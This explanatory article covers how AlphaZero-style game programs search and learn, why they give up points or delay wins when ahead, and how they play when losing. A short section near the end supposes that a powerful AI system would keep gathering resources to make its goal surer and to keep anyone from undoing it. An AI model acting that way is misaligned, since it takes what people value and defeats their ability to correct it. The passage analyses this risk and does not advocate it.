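# How AlphaZero plays in lost and unusual positions, and what this shows about learned game-playing systems

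## How does AlphaZero learn and choose its moves?

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The London company DeepMind announced it in December 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules but no openings, piece values or strategic advice. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and went on to beat the champion programs of the day. Players and researchers who have studied AlphaZero and similar programs report that the programs give up points when they are winning, play strange moves when they are losing, and misjudge positions that their own games seldom reach. Explaining these habits requires understanding how the programs learn and search.

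### The programs

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, played only Go. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. It became famous by beating Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers using examples, and AlphaGo's first examples were the moves of human experts.

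AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without human games. It also used one network in place of the earlier two, and it no longer judged a position by playing fast random games from it to the end (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

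AlphaZero uses the same method as AlphaGo Zero, without the parts specific to Go. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that in the final evaluation AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

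DeepMind never released any of these programs, so outsiders cannot give AlphaZero a position of their own choosing and see what it does. DeepMind's announcement of the final results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*) offers the papers and several hundred game records, and the *Science* paper came with pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-code). Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, complained that the missing code and models, together with the amount of computing required, made the approach very hard to reproduce or study, and they built their own open version at Facebook.

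Two other open programs matter more here: Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which plays chess, and KataGo, which plays Go. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started Lc0 by adapting Leela Zero, an open Go program, and the project spreads its training over many machines. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo's first main version in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, whereas DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Both programs follow AlphaZero's method closely but not exactly, so findings about them are indirect evidence about AlphaZero.

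### How the program picks a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a network and a search. The network takes in the current position and the last few before it, and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy, also called the prior, gives each legal move a probability before the search looks ahead. The value is a number from -1 to +1 that estimates how the game will end for the side to move, where -1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

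AlphaZero's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position as the root, by adding one position at a time.

1. Starting at the root, the program follows one move after another down the tree until it comes to a position that the network has not yet evaluated, called a leaf.
2. The network evaluates the leaf. Its policy supplies priors for the moves that lead on from there, and its value becomes the estimate for the leaf itself.
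3. That value travels back up the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and the program recalculates its average value to include the new estimate. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the value counts with opposite signs for the two sides.

The program repeats this 800 times for each move in training, and far more often in a serious match, where it examines about 60,000 positions a second. Then it plays the move at the root with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a high average might rest on two or three lucky evaluations.

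What remains is how the program chooses a branch in the first step. It uses a rule called PUCT. In the version that Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set out, the program takes, at each position s, the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols mean:

- Q(s, a): the average value of all the leaves the search has reached through move a;
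- P(s, a): the prior, the network's probability for move a;
- N(s): the number of visits to the position s;
- N(s, a): the number of those visits that went on through move a;
- C(s): the exploration rate, which sets how much weight the second term gets.

The first term favours moves that have scored well in the search so far. The second is a bonus for moves with a high probability from the network, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

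Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 70 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05. With C(s) at about 1.25, A's bonus is 0.11 and its total is 0.21, while B's bonus is 0.25 and its total is 0.30. The program looks at B next, although B has the lower average. If B's four visits had averaged -0.20, its total would have been 0.05 and the program would have looked at A instead.

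C(s) grows slowly. It equals log((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25, with the constants from DeepMind's pseudocode, which a GitHub user reposted (erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*). C(s) is about 1.29 after 800 visits and about 5.2 after a million.

Wu points out that if every move has the same average value, Q, only the bonuses affect which move the program searches next. The program keeps evening up the bonuses until each move's visits are roughly proportional to its prior, so the network's first guess determines which move it plays.

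A move with no visits has no average value yet, so the program has to assume one. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero assumes 0, the value of a draw. Lc0 takes the parent position's average and subtracts a little, on the reasoning that untried moves are probably worse than those the search has tried. KataGo does much the same.

Conventional chess programs use minimax instead of averaging. Minimax values a position by the line in which each side plays its best moves, and ignores the other lines. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) defend averaging by arguing that a neural network's stray errors tend to cancel out over a large tree, whereas minimax carries the biggest of them up to the root. A drawback of averaging is that one strong reply by the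 opponent lowers the average of a bad move only gradually, as the search visits that reply more often.

The search adds a lot of strength. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the same network played its most probable move without searching. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

### How the network learns

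At the start of training, the network's numbers are random, and its play is more or less random too. The program improves by playing games against itself, adjusting the network to fit those games, and repeating the process with the adjusted network.

Each training game begins from the normal starting position, and the program chooses the moves for both sides with the search described above. It varies its play in two ways. It mixes random noise into the priors at the root, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight, so that every legal move has some chance of being searched. For the first 30 moves, counting each side's turns separately, it also picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, so a move with 600 of 800 visits has a three in four chance of being played. After that it always plays the most visited move, as it does in matches.

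The game runs until the rules end it or it reaches a length limit (AlphaGo Zero also resigned games it rated as clearly lost, to save computing time). The result z is then -1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. The program stores every position of the game with two labels: z, seen from the side to move, and π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. Training draws positions at random from a large pool of recent games and adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

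(z - v)² - π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for the position, p is its policy, and θ is all of its adjustable numbers. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the side to move won, the penalty is (1 - 0.2)², or 0.64. In the second term, π · log p is the sum over all moves of the visit share times the logarithm of the prior. This term is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares, so it trains the network to predict at once what the search took 800 steps to find. The next search then starts from better priors. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large.

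For chess, DeepMind ran this loop until it had adjusted the network 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. The run reported in the preprint took nine hours and used 44 million games.

### Only the winner counts

AlphaZero's training loss does not take into account how a game was won. Zahavy and colleagues explain that in chess, every move before the last earns a reward of 0, and the program does not discount results that come later. A checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in ninety are therefore both worth +1.

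In Go the same rule discards the score. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and at the end each counts the points that their stones occupy or surround. The difference between the two counts is what a human player would call the margin. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out ties. If Black ends with 185 of the 361 points and White with 176, Black is 9 ahead on the board and wins by 1.5. Move a single point from Black to White and the lead is 7, so White wins by half a point. For AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero that one point is the difference between +1 and -1, while another fifty points on top of a won game change nothing. (Some later programs put the score into the reward as well.)

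Komi was also constant for AlphaGo Zero. Its network received the stones, the recent history and the colour to move as input, but not the komi, so the network could not account for a change in komi. KataGo's network receives the komi as an input, and Wu varied it at random during training.

Players of unequal strength often even out a game with a handicap. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and has two or more stones on the board before White's first move. In chess, the stronger player gives odds, for example by starting without a knight. Either way, the stronger player begins from a position that is probably lost against good play.

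### Only its own games count

AlphaZero trains only on games against itself, all of which start from the normal opening position. The network can't learn from handicap games, composed chess puzzles or positions that only a weak player would blunder into unless self-play produces them or something like them. Random choices in the first 30 moves widen the range of positions it sees. After that, both sides play the program's preferred moves, except when noise in the priors leads to a different move.

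During the search, the network evaluates many positions that never occur in the game, including the results of terrible moves. But the program stores only the positions that came up on the board. If the network misjudges a position in a side branch and the game goes another way, the game's result doesn't directly correct the error. Correction then depends on how well what the network learns from the stored positions generalises.

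Every position in chess or Go has a game-theoretic value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from that point. In the strict sense, a position is lost for a side if this value is a loss for that side. In chess the value is -1, 0 or +1 (a loss, draw or win), and most experts believe the starting position is a draw. In Go with a komi of 7.5, no game can end tied on points, so one side is lost against perfect play before the first stone is placed.

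The network learns from the results of games between two copies of an imperfect player, not from these values. Suppose the same Go position comes up in 100 training games, and the side to move loses 80 of them and wins 20. The total of (z - v)² over those games is smallest when v equals the average of z, which is -0.6, so training pushes v towards that number. A position with a value of -0.6 could be lost against perfect play, or it could even be a win that the program has not learned to find.

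With unlimited games and an unlimited network, the two quantities might converge. Zahavy and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, think chess is too large for that in practice. They say AlphaZero settles on one solution that is, with luck, close to optimal. Which solution it reaches depends on its memory, its computing power and the games it has played. They add that this solution may generalise poorly to situations that did not occur in training.

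## Why do these programs give up points, or delay the win, when they are ahead?

Go players noticed that AlphaGo let its lead shrink towards the end of games it was winning. Chess players later saw Lc0 take more than sixty moves to reach a checkmate that was seven moves away. A reward based only on the result could explain both behaviours. The other explanation, which DeepMind's chief executive has offered for AlphaGo, is that playing this way makes the win safer.

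### Shrinking leads in Go

Much of the evidence comes from Michael Redmond, an American professional who holds 9 dan, the highest rank in Go. Around New Year 2017, a version of AlphaGo called Master played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all. Redmond admired how Master simplified complicated positions. But in the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), he complained of "a disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame", which left Master winning by the smallest possible margin.

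DeepMind then published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and Redmond reviewed them on video over the following years. He thought that this AlphaGo had "changed dramatically" since the Master games, but he still found narrow finishes. He announced his review of game 44 in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020), describing two big groups of stones that might have died but survived, "and a half point difference of course". The American Go E-Journal also quoted him on game 40, which looked to him like a game between two people until "it gets weird in the endgame". One viewer of the series says that the winning side typically leads by a point or two some 20 moves from the end, and that the lead then shrinks to half a point but never becomes a loss.

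These are impressions, and a half-point result alone is weak evidence that the leader gave up points. Game 4 was also decided by half a point, but according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 4*, Redmond found the territory very close throughout and thought correct play led to exactly that margin. Cases where the leader had a move worth more points and played another one are better evidence.

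The most famous example is AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, on 23 May 2017 in Wuzhen, China. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo AI narrowly beats the world's top human Go player* (2017) reports that AlphaGo held a significant lead for most of the game. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told the press afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin, and takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), which carried his remarks, adds that the public had not seen such a margin in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol because all of those games ended in resignation before anyone counted the score.

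### Delayed wins in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, so a winning program can waste only pieces and time. Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, found that Lc0 wasted both. In May 2020 he played Lc0 version 0.24.1 against Stockfish 11 at a fast pace, 40 moves in three minutes, and posted one of the games in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*. He considered the game won for Lc0 from move 40.

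By move 55 Lc0 had captured Stockfish's last pawn and had a knight and three pawns against a lone bishop. At move 107 it pushed one of the pawns to a square where the bishop could take it. At move 122 it promoted another to a queen. The bishop took the queen and Lc0's king took the bishop, which left Stockfish with only its king. At move 128 Stockfish's readout showed a forced mate in seven moves. Lc0 promoted its last pawn at move 135, to a rook instead of a queen, and at move 143 it left its knight where the enemy king could take it.

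A rook and king can still force mate against a bare king, but Lc0 now had to do it within the limit set by the fifty-move rule. Under that rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Lc0 moved its king and rook around aimlessly for about forty moves, then closed in and gave mate on move 192, its 49th move after losing the knight.

Lc0 recorded its evaluations during the game on a scale that resembles an advantage in pawns and stops at +128. It put its advantage at +41 just before it lost the knight and at +70 one move later, so losing a piece did not lower its evaluation. The evaluation then fell almost steadily, to +7 at move 183, as the fifty-move limit approached. As more of the continuations in its search ended in draws, some moves became better than others, and Lc0 began to play them.

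In another forum thread, *Leela endgame training?*, the first poster similarly complained that Lc0 played a simple queen ending aimlessly even though it had access to tablebases, databases that give the result of perfect play for every position with few pieces. Tablebases don't solve the problem if the program uses them only to check whether a position is won, because all winning moves then still look equally good. The release notice for Lc0 version 0.25 calls such play "shuffling" and announces a new network output, a forecast of the number of moves left in the game, which might reduce it.

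Some of the early trouble may have come from a bug. A participant in the thread where Brausch posted his game wrote in 2018 that faulty handling of the fifty-move rule had affected almost all of Lc0's training up to then.

### Does the slack move make the win safer?

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, wrote notes after each game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the second game, some of AlphaGo's moves puzzled commentators because they gave up points for no apparent gain. Irpan saw two possible explanations for such a move. The search might have failed to detect that the move lowered AlphaGo's chances of winning, in which case it was a mistake. Or the search might have found that the move raised those chances, for instance by forcing a series of replies that left less room for surprises. Irpan called this "consolidation" and argued that it is the more likely explanation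 if the program goes on to win.

That inference overlooks a third possibility. A program whose objective doesn't include points could give some up for no reason and still win. Irpan himself insists in his notes that AlphaGo distinguishes only wins from losses and has "no second goal", which allows for this possibility.

An example with numbers separates safety from indifference. Suppose AlphaZero has to choose between two moves late in a game of Go:

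- Move A wins by about 15 points with probability 0.990.
- Move B wins by half a point with probability 0.995.

A win counts +1 and a loss -1, so a move that wins with probability p has an expected result of 2p - 1. The expected result is 0.980 for A and 0.990 for B. If these estimates are right, B is the better move for a player who only wants to win. It gives up more than 14 points but halves the risk of losing, from 1% to 0.5%. Hassabis described this kind of choice.

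If A also wins with probability 0.995, both moves are worth 0.990, and the reward is no reason to prefer either. With equal average values, the visits roughly follow the priors. If the priors are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, about 320 of 800 visits go to A and 480 to B. The program then plays B, giving up more than 14 points without making the win any more likely. Training won't correct this, because the network learns to copy the visit shares and the game ends in a win whichever move the program chose.

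In practice, the values of two moves are never exactly equal. Small errors in the network's estimates will often decide which move the program plays, and when the values are close to +1 or -1, even a real difference between the moves may be too small to guide the search.

One could test the two explanations by having a strong program take over after each move. If B is safer, the program should lose less often after B than after A. If the original program was merely indifferent, the two rates should be the same. Anyone with an open program such as KataGo could run this test, but it would take many games. To have an 80% chance of telling a win rate of 0.990 from one of 0.995 at the usual significance level, one needs about 4,700 games from each position.

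The timing of a move that gives up points can suggest why the program played it. While groups are still in danger, giving up points can reduce the risk of losing a fight. At the end of a game of Go, the borders are nearly closed and players can count what each remaining move is worth. Giving up a point then removes no danger and leaves a smaller lead to absorb later mistakes. So the simplifying that Redmond admired in Master's middle game looks like a way to reduce risk, while the points it dropped in the endgame look more like a sign that the margin of victory didn't affect its choice of moves.

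Indifference also explains the size of the final margin. A professional opponent takes every point it can, so careless play can only shrink the lead. The lead stops shrinking at half a point because losing one more point would turn a win (+1) into a loss (-1), which is a large enough difference to guide the search. In self-play the losing side is the same program, so it is less clear why it would take those points so reliably. The game against Ke Jie may well contain both kinds of move, and the final score is not enough to tell them apart.

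For chess, the forum user SmurfOnSteroids, in *Theory*, defends Lc0's strange queen sacrifices against another program, Chiron, as a safe way to win. SmurfOnSteroids argues that clearing the board leaves a simple mate, and that promoting a pawn to a rook instead of a queen lowers the risk of stalemate, a draw that occurs when the side to move is not in check but has no legal move. This could explain why Lc0 traded its queen for a bishop in Brausch's game, and perhaps why it promoted to a rook. It doesn't explain why Lc0 lost a knight for nothing. The aimless moves that followed brought the game to within a move or so of a draw.

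### Is a move bad if it still wins?

In October 2017 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, took questions from the public on Reddit. One questioner cited Redmond's reviews and said that AlphaGo clearly played bad moves that no human professional would play. Silver replied that such moves are bad only if the aim is to maximise the score, as a human would, and asked, "if the lower scoring move leads to a sure win - is it really bad?"

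He is right by the standard of AlphaGo's reward, which makes two moves that both win for certain equally good, even though Redmond may dislike losing the points. The reply is also consistent with both explanations, because the win is certain whether or not the slack move helped to secure it.

AlphaGo was never sure of winning before the last few moves. It had only an estimate from a network and a search. Irpan observed that people like to be several points ahead because they know their forecasts are fuzzy. He thought game programs don't need that margin because they have measured their uncertainty exactly, but they haven't. If the value output is wrong, the points a program gave up could have protected its win.

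Relaxed play by a program that is winning looks the same as relaxed play by one that has misjudged the position. Reviewing a game between Master and AlphaGo Zero for the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond felt that Master was "closing up shop", as it had done when it was ahead of human opponents. But he wondered whether it had misread a 60-move sequence that decided whether a group of stones lived or died. Lc0's users also report real losses from relaxed play. A post in the forum thread *Endgame analysis* warns that when Lc0 has many ways to win, it may pass over the best of them and "throw away the win".

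### The same indecision without search or self-play

A program that uses neither tree search nor self-play training also plays this way when it is ahead, so neither can be the only cause. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They labelled every legal move in each position with Stockfish's estimate of the win percentage. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted percentage. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess.

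Ruoss and colleagues describe "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory". In one game, their smallest network had a knight check that led to mate in three moves, but played a different one that led to mate in five. Because the network has no knowledge of its earlier moves, it could switch to a third plan on the next turn. The program sometimes drew or even lost such games because each extra move was another chance to blunder.

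This behavior comes from the training labels. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every forced mate as a win percentage of 100, whether it took two moves or twenty, and sorted the percentages into 128 equal classes. Their formula for converting Stockfish's scores into percentages puts any advantage of more than about 13 pawns in the top class along with the forced mates. The labels don't distinguish between moves in that class, so small differences in the network's predictions determine which one it plays. Although the program lacks AlphaZero's self-play and tree search, both systems have a training target that treats quick and slow wins the same.

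Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among winning moves that the network can't tell apart. When the network rates its top five moves all above 99%, and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first. That works, but it doesn't improve the network itself. The same weakness may help explain why the program's rating was only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues point out that people tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on, so it has to actually win the game.

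A newer method makes the network more decisive without outside help. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took a network from the Lc0 project and retrained it by self-play to choose moves without search. During training it picks its moves at random in proportion to

P(s, a)^(1/τ(s))

where P(s, a) is the prior, as in PUCT. The temperature τ(s) is the entropy of the network's forecast of a win, a draw or a loss, a measure of how open the result still is.

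If two moves have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the forecast is 40% win, 30% draw and 30% loss, τ is about 1.09 and the program picks the first move 1.6 times as often as the second. If the forecast is 98% win and 1% each for a draw and a loss, τ drops to about 0.11 and the ratio rises to nearly 100. The program therefore almost always plays its most probable move in a decided position, and Miłosz and colleagues reserve their training games for positions where the result is in doubt. The most probable move may not be the fastest way to win, because the reward in this training still depends only on whether the game is won, drawn or lost.

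### Does indifference amount to restraint?

Many people in AI safety debates worry that a powerful AI system with almost any goal would keep gathering resources and leave little for anyone else. Some have offered AlphaGo as a hopeful counterexample, because it was stronger than any human player but still left points on the board that it could have taken. Its goal had a ceiling, beyond which extra points added nothing. If the goals of a much more powerful system also had a ceiling, that system might leave people a share of the world because taking it would bring no gain.

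The example shows that great skill in pursuing a goal does not by itself make a system take everything it can. How much it takes depends on what its training rewarded, and a program that receives +1 for any win gains nothing from a larger margin.

But the reward gives the program no reason to keep that surplus either. In the example with two equal moves, AlphaZero gave up more than 14 points because its prior for B was higher. It would have taken the points if the two priors had been swapped, since the reward favored neither move. Lc0 gave away a knight in a way that did not help Stockfish, which shows that an indifferent program can also waste what it doesn't need.

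The program's indifference to extra points also ends as soon as they improve its chance of winning even slightly. If taking those points raised the probability of winning from 0.995 to 0.996, the reward would favour taking all of them. In Go this matters less and less as the game goes on, because the rules end the game and fix the result. A system acting in the real world may never reach a point where the result is fixed, so it could nearly always use more resources to make a little surer that it has achieved its goal and that nobody will undo it.

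The points AlphaGo gave up against Ke Jie had no value for its goal of winning and very little for his, since a loss by half a point is still a loss. He lost all three games of the match. People who hope that an AI system will leave something for them need it to leave things they value, and the system may well be able to use those things too.

A small change to the reward removes this indifference to the margin of victory. KataGo's training adds a term for the score, so its search favors the larger of two equally certain wins. Many goals that people might give an AI system, such as earning money for a company, are more like a score than a win because there is always more to get.

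## Is there good evidence that they play badly when losing?

On 13 March 2016 AlphaGo lost a game to the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, after a run of moves that looked absurd to the professionals watching. Much of the belief that these programs play badly when they are losing goes back to that game. The belief combines three separate claims:

- Late recognition: the program's value stays high after its position has turned bad.
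- Pointless moves: the value has fallen, and the program plays moves that gain nothing or damage its own position.
- Weak resistance: the value has fallen, and the program's moves leave the opponent an easy win when other moves would have made the win hard to find.

Recognising a loss late is a fault in the program's judgement, while pointless moves and weak resistance are faults in its choice of moves. A program that evaluated every position perfectly could still give its pieces away once its evaluation reached -1, a certain loss. The evidence for late recognition is fairly good. The evidence for pointless moves comes mostly from the game against Lee, and there is hardly any for weak resistance.

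### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had already won the first three games of the five-game match. In the fourth, Lee played White and took territory in the corners and along the edges, while AlphaGo built a large area of influence in the centre and at the top. Lee then invaded that area. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game.

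At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo took about a minute to reply, its usual thinking time, and made a mistake. In the online discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, the Go players Solomon and Kirby agreed that AlphaGo should have played directly below Lee's stone, which would have made the game much harder for Lee.

Lee's move 78 may not have worked against the best reply, although it became famous as a stroke of genius. Michael Redmond, who had commentated on the game live, went over it with DeepMind's researchers that evening and the next morning, and became convinced that the wedge failed (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). AI Sensei, a company that sells computer reviews of Go games, came to a similar view using a later program, KataGo, which keeps a comfortable lead after move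 78 in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020). If Redmond and AI Sensei are right, AlphaGo was still winning when it made its mistake at move 79, so that move is not an example of bad play in a losing position.

Google put the chance of a human playing Lee's move at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably comes from AlphaGo's policy, which had learned from human games. The search hardly explores a move with a prior that small. In AlphaZero's version of PUCT, after 800 visits to a position, an untried move with a prior of 0.1 gets a bonus of about 3.6, while one with a prior of 0.0001 gets 0.004.

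The wedge's low prior could explain why AlphaGo allowed it, but doesn't fully explain the bad reply, because by then Lee's stone was on the board. One participant in Solomon and Kirby's discussion suggested that the low prior could also have affected the reply, because the search can reuse its work from earlier turns and has little to build on after a move it has hardly examined. But a low prior doesn't always stop AlphaGo from finding a move. It played move 37 of the second game itself, and Google gave that move the same odds of 1 in 10,000.

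The best evidence that AlphaGo recognised the trouble late is how its value estimate changed next. Demis Hassabis reported the estimate during the game in tweets that us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* reprints. The value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 (0.4 on the scale from -1 to +1), and the figure "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo made four moves, from 79 to 85, before the estimate dropped. The AlphaGo team called a lasting misjudgement of this kind a delusion, and later worked to remove such errors.

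Nobody knows the game-theoretic value of these positions, so it is hard to say how wrong the 70% was. Commentators thought that Lee took the lead only around move 92, and they found nothing wrong with AlphaGo's moves 83 and 85. The moves that looked absurd began at 87, when the estimate fell, and went on until 101. These moves are the main evidence for pointless play, and the timing fits, because AlphaGo played normally until its estimate dropped.

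But AlphaGo's position may not have been lost when it began playing the strange moves. One professional placed the final losing move at 105, after the strange ones. On that view, AlphaGo could still have saved the game at move 87, and its strange moves helped to lose it.

DeepMind had set AlphaGo to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and it resigned only after move 180. If that rule worked as described, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was still at least 20% when it played its worst moves. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on every move looking equally lost.

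AlphaGo also played well at times after the estimate fell, and commentators praised its tactics between moves 131 and 141. Its play later became strange again. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes odd moves towards the end that cost AlphaGo points and were "seemingly to test Lee". Lee had used up his two hours and had a minute for each move, but he answered accurately.

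AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin, so a failed gamble that turned a small defeat into a larger one did not lower its reward. Such a gamble makes sense only if the opponent might plausibly miss the reply, and for most of AlphaGo's moves from 87 to 101, it seems any professional would have seen the reply at once. To show that AlphaGo also resisted weakly, one would have to identify other moves that would have given Lee more trouble, but commentaries on the game mostly focus on the objectively best moves.

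The fifth game shows the risk of judging a move by how it looks. AlphaGo made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed a group of its own stones, and spectators wondered whether it had blundered again. The European champion Fan Hui later studied DeepMind's data on the game. In *Challenge Match*, he calls the choice foolish from a human point of view, but he found that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had barely changed and that it "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". By move 68 the estimate was above 70%, and AlphaGo won.

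### AlphaZero's own losses

The AlphaGo that played Lee was an older design than AlphaZero. AlphaZero lost only six of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, far too few to establish a habit of playing badly when losing, even if all six showed the same fault.

In *A0 has same "tactical blindness bug" as Lc0*, on the TalkChess forum, chess enthusiast M ANSARI examines one of AlphaZero's published losses to Stockfish, dated 18 January 2018. After 79 moves, each side had six pawns and one piece, a knight for AlphaZero and a bishop for Stockfish. To keep the position level, AlphaZero had to move its king forward and keep Stockfish's king out. It moved its knight instead, and Stockfish's king came in and began taking pawns.

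M ANSARI gave the position to two programs about a year later. Stockfish rated the king move at 0.00 and the knight move at -3.56, which is like being three and a half pawns behind. Lc0 rated them at 0.07 and -0.07, so it ranked the right move first but hardly distinguished a draw from a loss. If AlphaZero's evaluations were similar, this would be another case of late recognition. But the published record lists only the moves, so it doesn't show what AlphaZero's evaluation was or when it fell.

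As with Lee's wedge, the blunder came before the position was lost. AlphaZero's later play is evidence against the other two claims. It used its knight to capture a pawn and free one of its own, which became a queen at move 88, four moves before Stockfish got one too. AlphaZero's ten moves from move 82 to move 91 match a line that Stockfish gave as best play in M ANSARI's analysis. AlphaZero then pushed another pawn to within two squares of promotion before the game ended at move 112. Many of these moves were nearly forced, so they don't prove that AlphaZero defended skilfully, but they were not aimless.

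AlphaZero lost far more often at Go than at chess, with AlphaGo Zero beating it in 39% of their games. Those losses would be much better evidence of how it plays when losing than six chess losses, but nobody seems to have published a study of them.

### Leela's defence against Stockfish

Lc0, or Leela, has lost many more games in public than AlphaZero. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler has followed it closely in the TCEC, a championship for chess programs. He also had some access to AlphaZero while he and Natasha Regan were writing a book about its chess.

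In the final of TCEC season 17, Leela beat Stockfish by 52.5 points to 47.5, with 17 wins, 12 losses and 71 draws. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler mostly praises Leela's defence, describing it as "extreme activity combined with a subtle appreciation of fortresses". A fortress is a set-up that the stronger side can't break into, even with extra material.

In game 11 Leela's king was stuck in the centre, and Sadler feared for it because he had lost many such positions to Stockfish himself. Leela got all its pieces into play and drew comfortably. In game 21 it gave up a couple of pawns to disrupt White's position before White could consolidate. Sadler compares this to AlphaZero's way of confusing its opponents. He found Leela's approach more successful than Stockfish's, which was to wait.

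Leela defended well in both games, drawing against one of the strongest programs in the world. Because it drew, the positions were probably difficult rather than lost, and a program that defends well in such positions might still play badly once a draw is no longer possible.

Stockfish, which does not learn by self-play, also made an odd move when it was losing. In game 12 it evaluated Leela's advantage at 5.25 pawns, then made a pawn push that Sadler felt helped Leela. He expected Leela to break through eventually, but Leela had been moving its pieces back and forth for a long while and was short of time. So a few strange moves by a losing AlphaZero-style program don't show that its method caused them, unless other programs play fewer such moves in similar positions.

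Sadler's report contains evidence both for and against the idea that Leela recognises danger late. In game 33, Stockfish's evaluation jumped to 3.77 in its own favour while Leela's still stood at 0.28. Stockfish soon broke through with a rook move that Leela had not predicted. In game 61, Stockfish again evaluated its position as somewhere between clearly better and winning, while Leela evaluated it as nearly equal. This time Leela had found a fortress, and the game was a draw. So a near-equal evaluation during an attack can mean either that the engine has missed the danger or that it has assessed the position better than its opponent, and only the rest of the game or deeper analysis shows which.

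Sadler analysed in detail a game that Leela lost in the season 20 final in January 2021. Leela was slightly worse but defending fairly comfortably when it moved its king into the corner on move 78. Stockfish's evaluation of its own advantage rose from 0.52 to 0.92. Stockfish then played a bishop move that Leela's search had barely considered. Leela replied in 34 seconds, spent 10 seconds on its next move, and blundered. Stockfish sacrificed a knight and won about forty moves later.

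In *Anatomy of a blunder*, Sadler (2021) ran a copy of Leela on his own computer to find out what had happened. Of the 64.2 million positions it examined before choosing the king move, 98.9% followed from that move and about 0.1% from the alternative that Stockfish preferred. Letting the search run longer didn't help, because it still spent nearly all its time on the king move.

The blunder two moves later was different, because more time would probably have prevented it. Sadler's copy of Leela found the knight sacrifice after searching 8.4 million positions. Leela searched only 1.8 million in the match, and Sadler estimates that it needed about a minute to find the move. His copy rejected the sacrifice at first because it missed that White could then sacrifice the queen too. He thinks such programs are prone to this error because giving up a queen for nothing is usually terrible and so gets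 a very low prior. His copy was not identical to the Leela that played the match, so the figures are only a guide.

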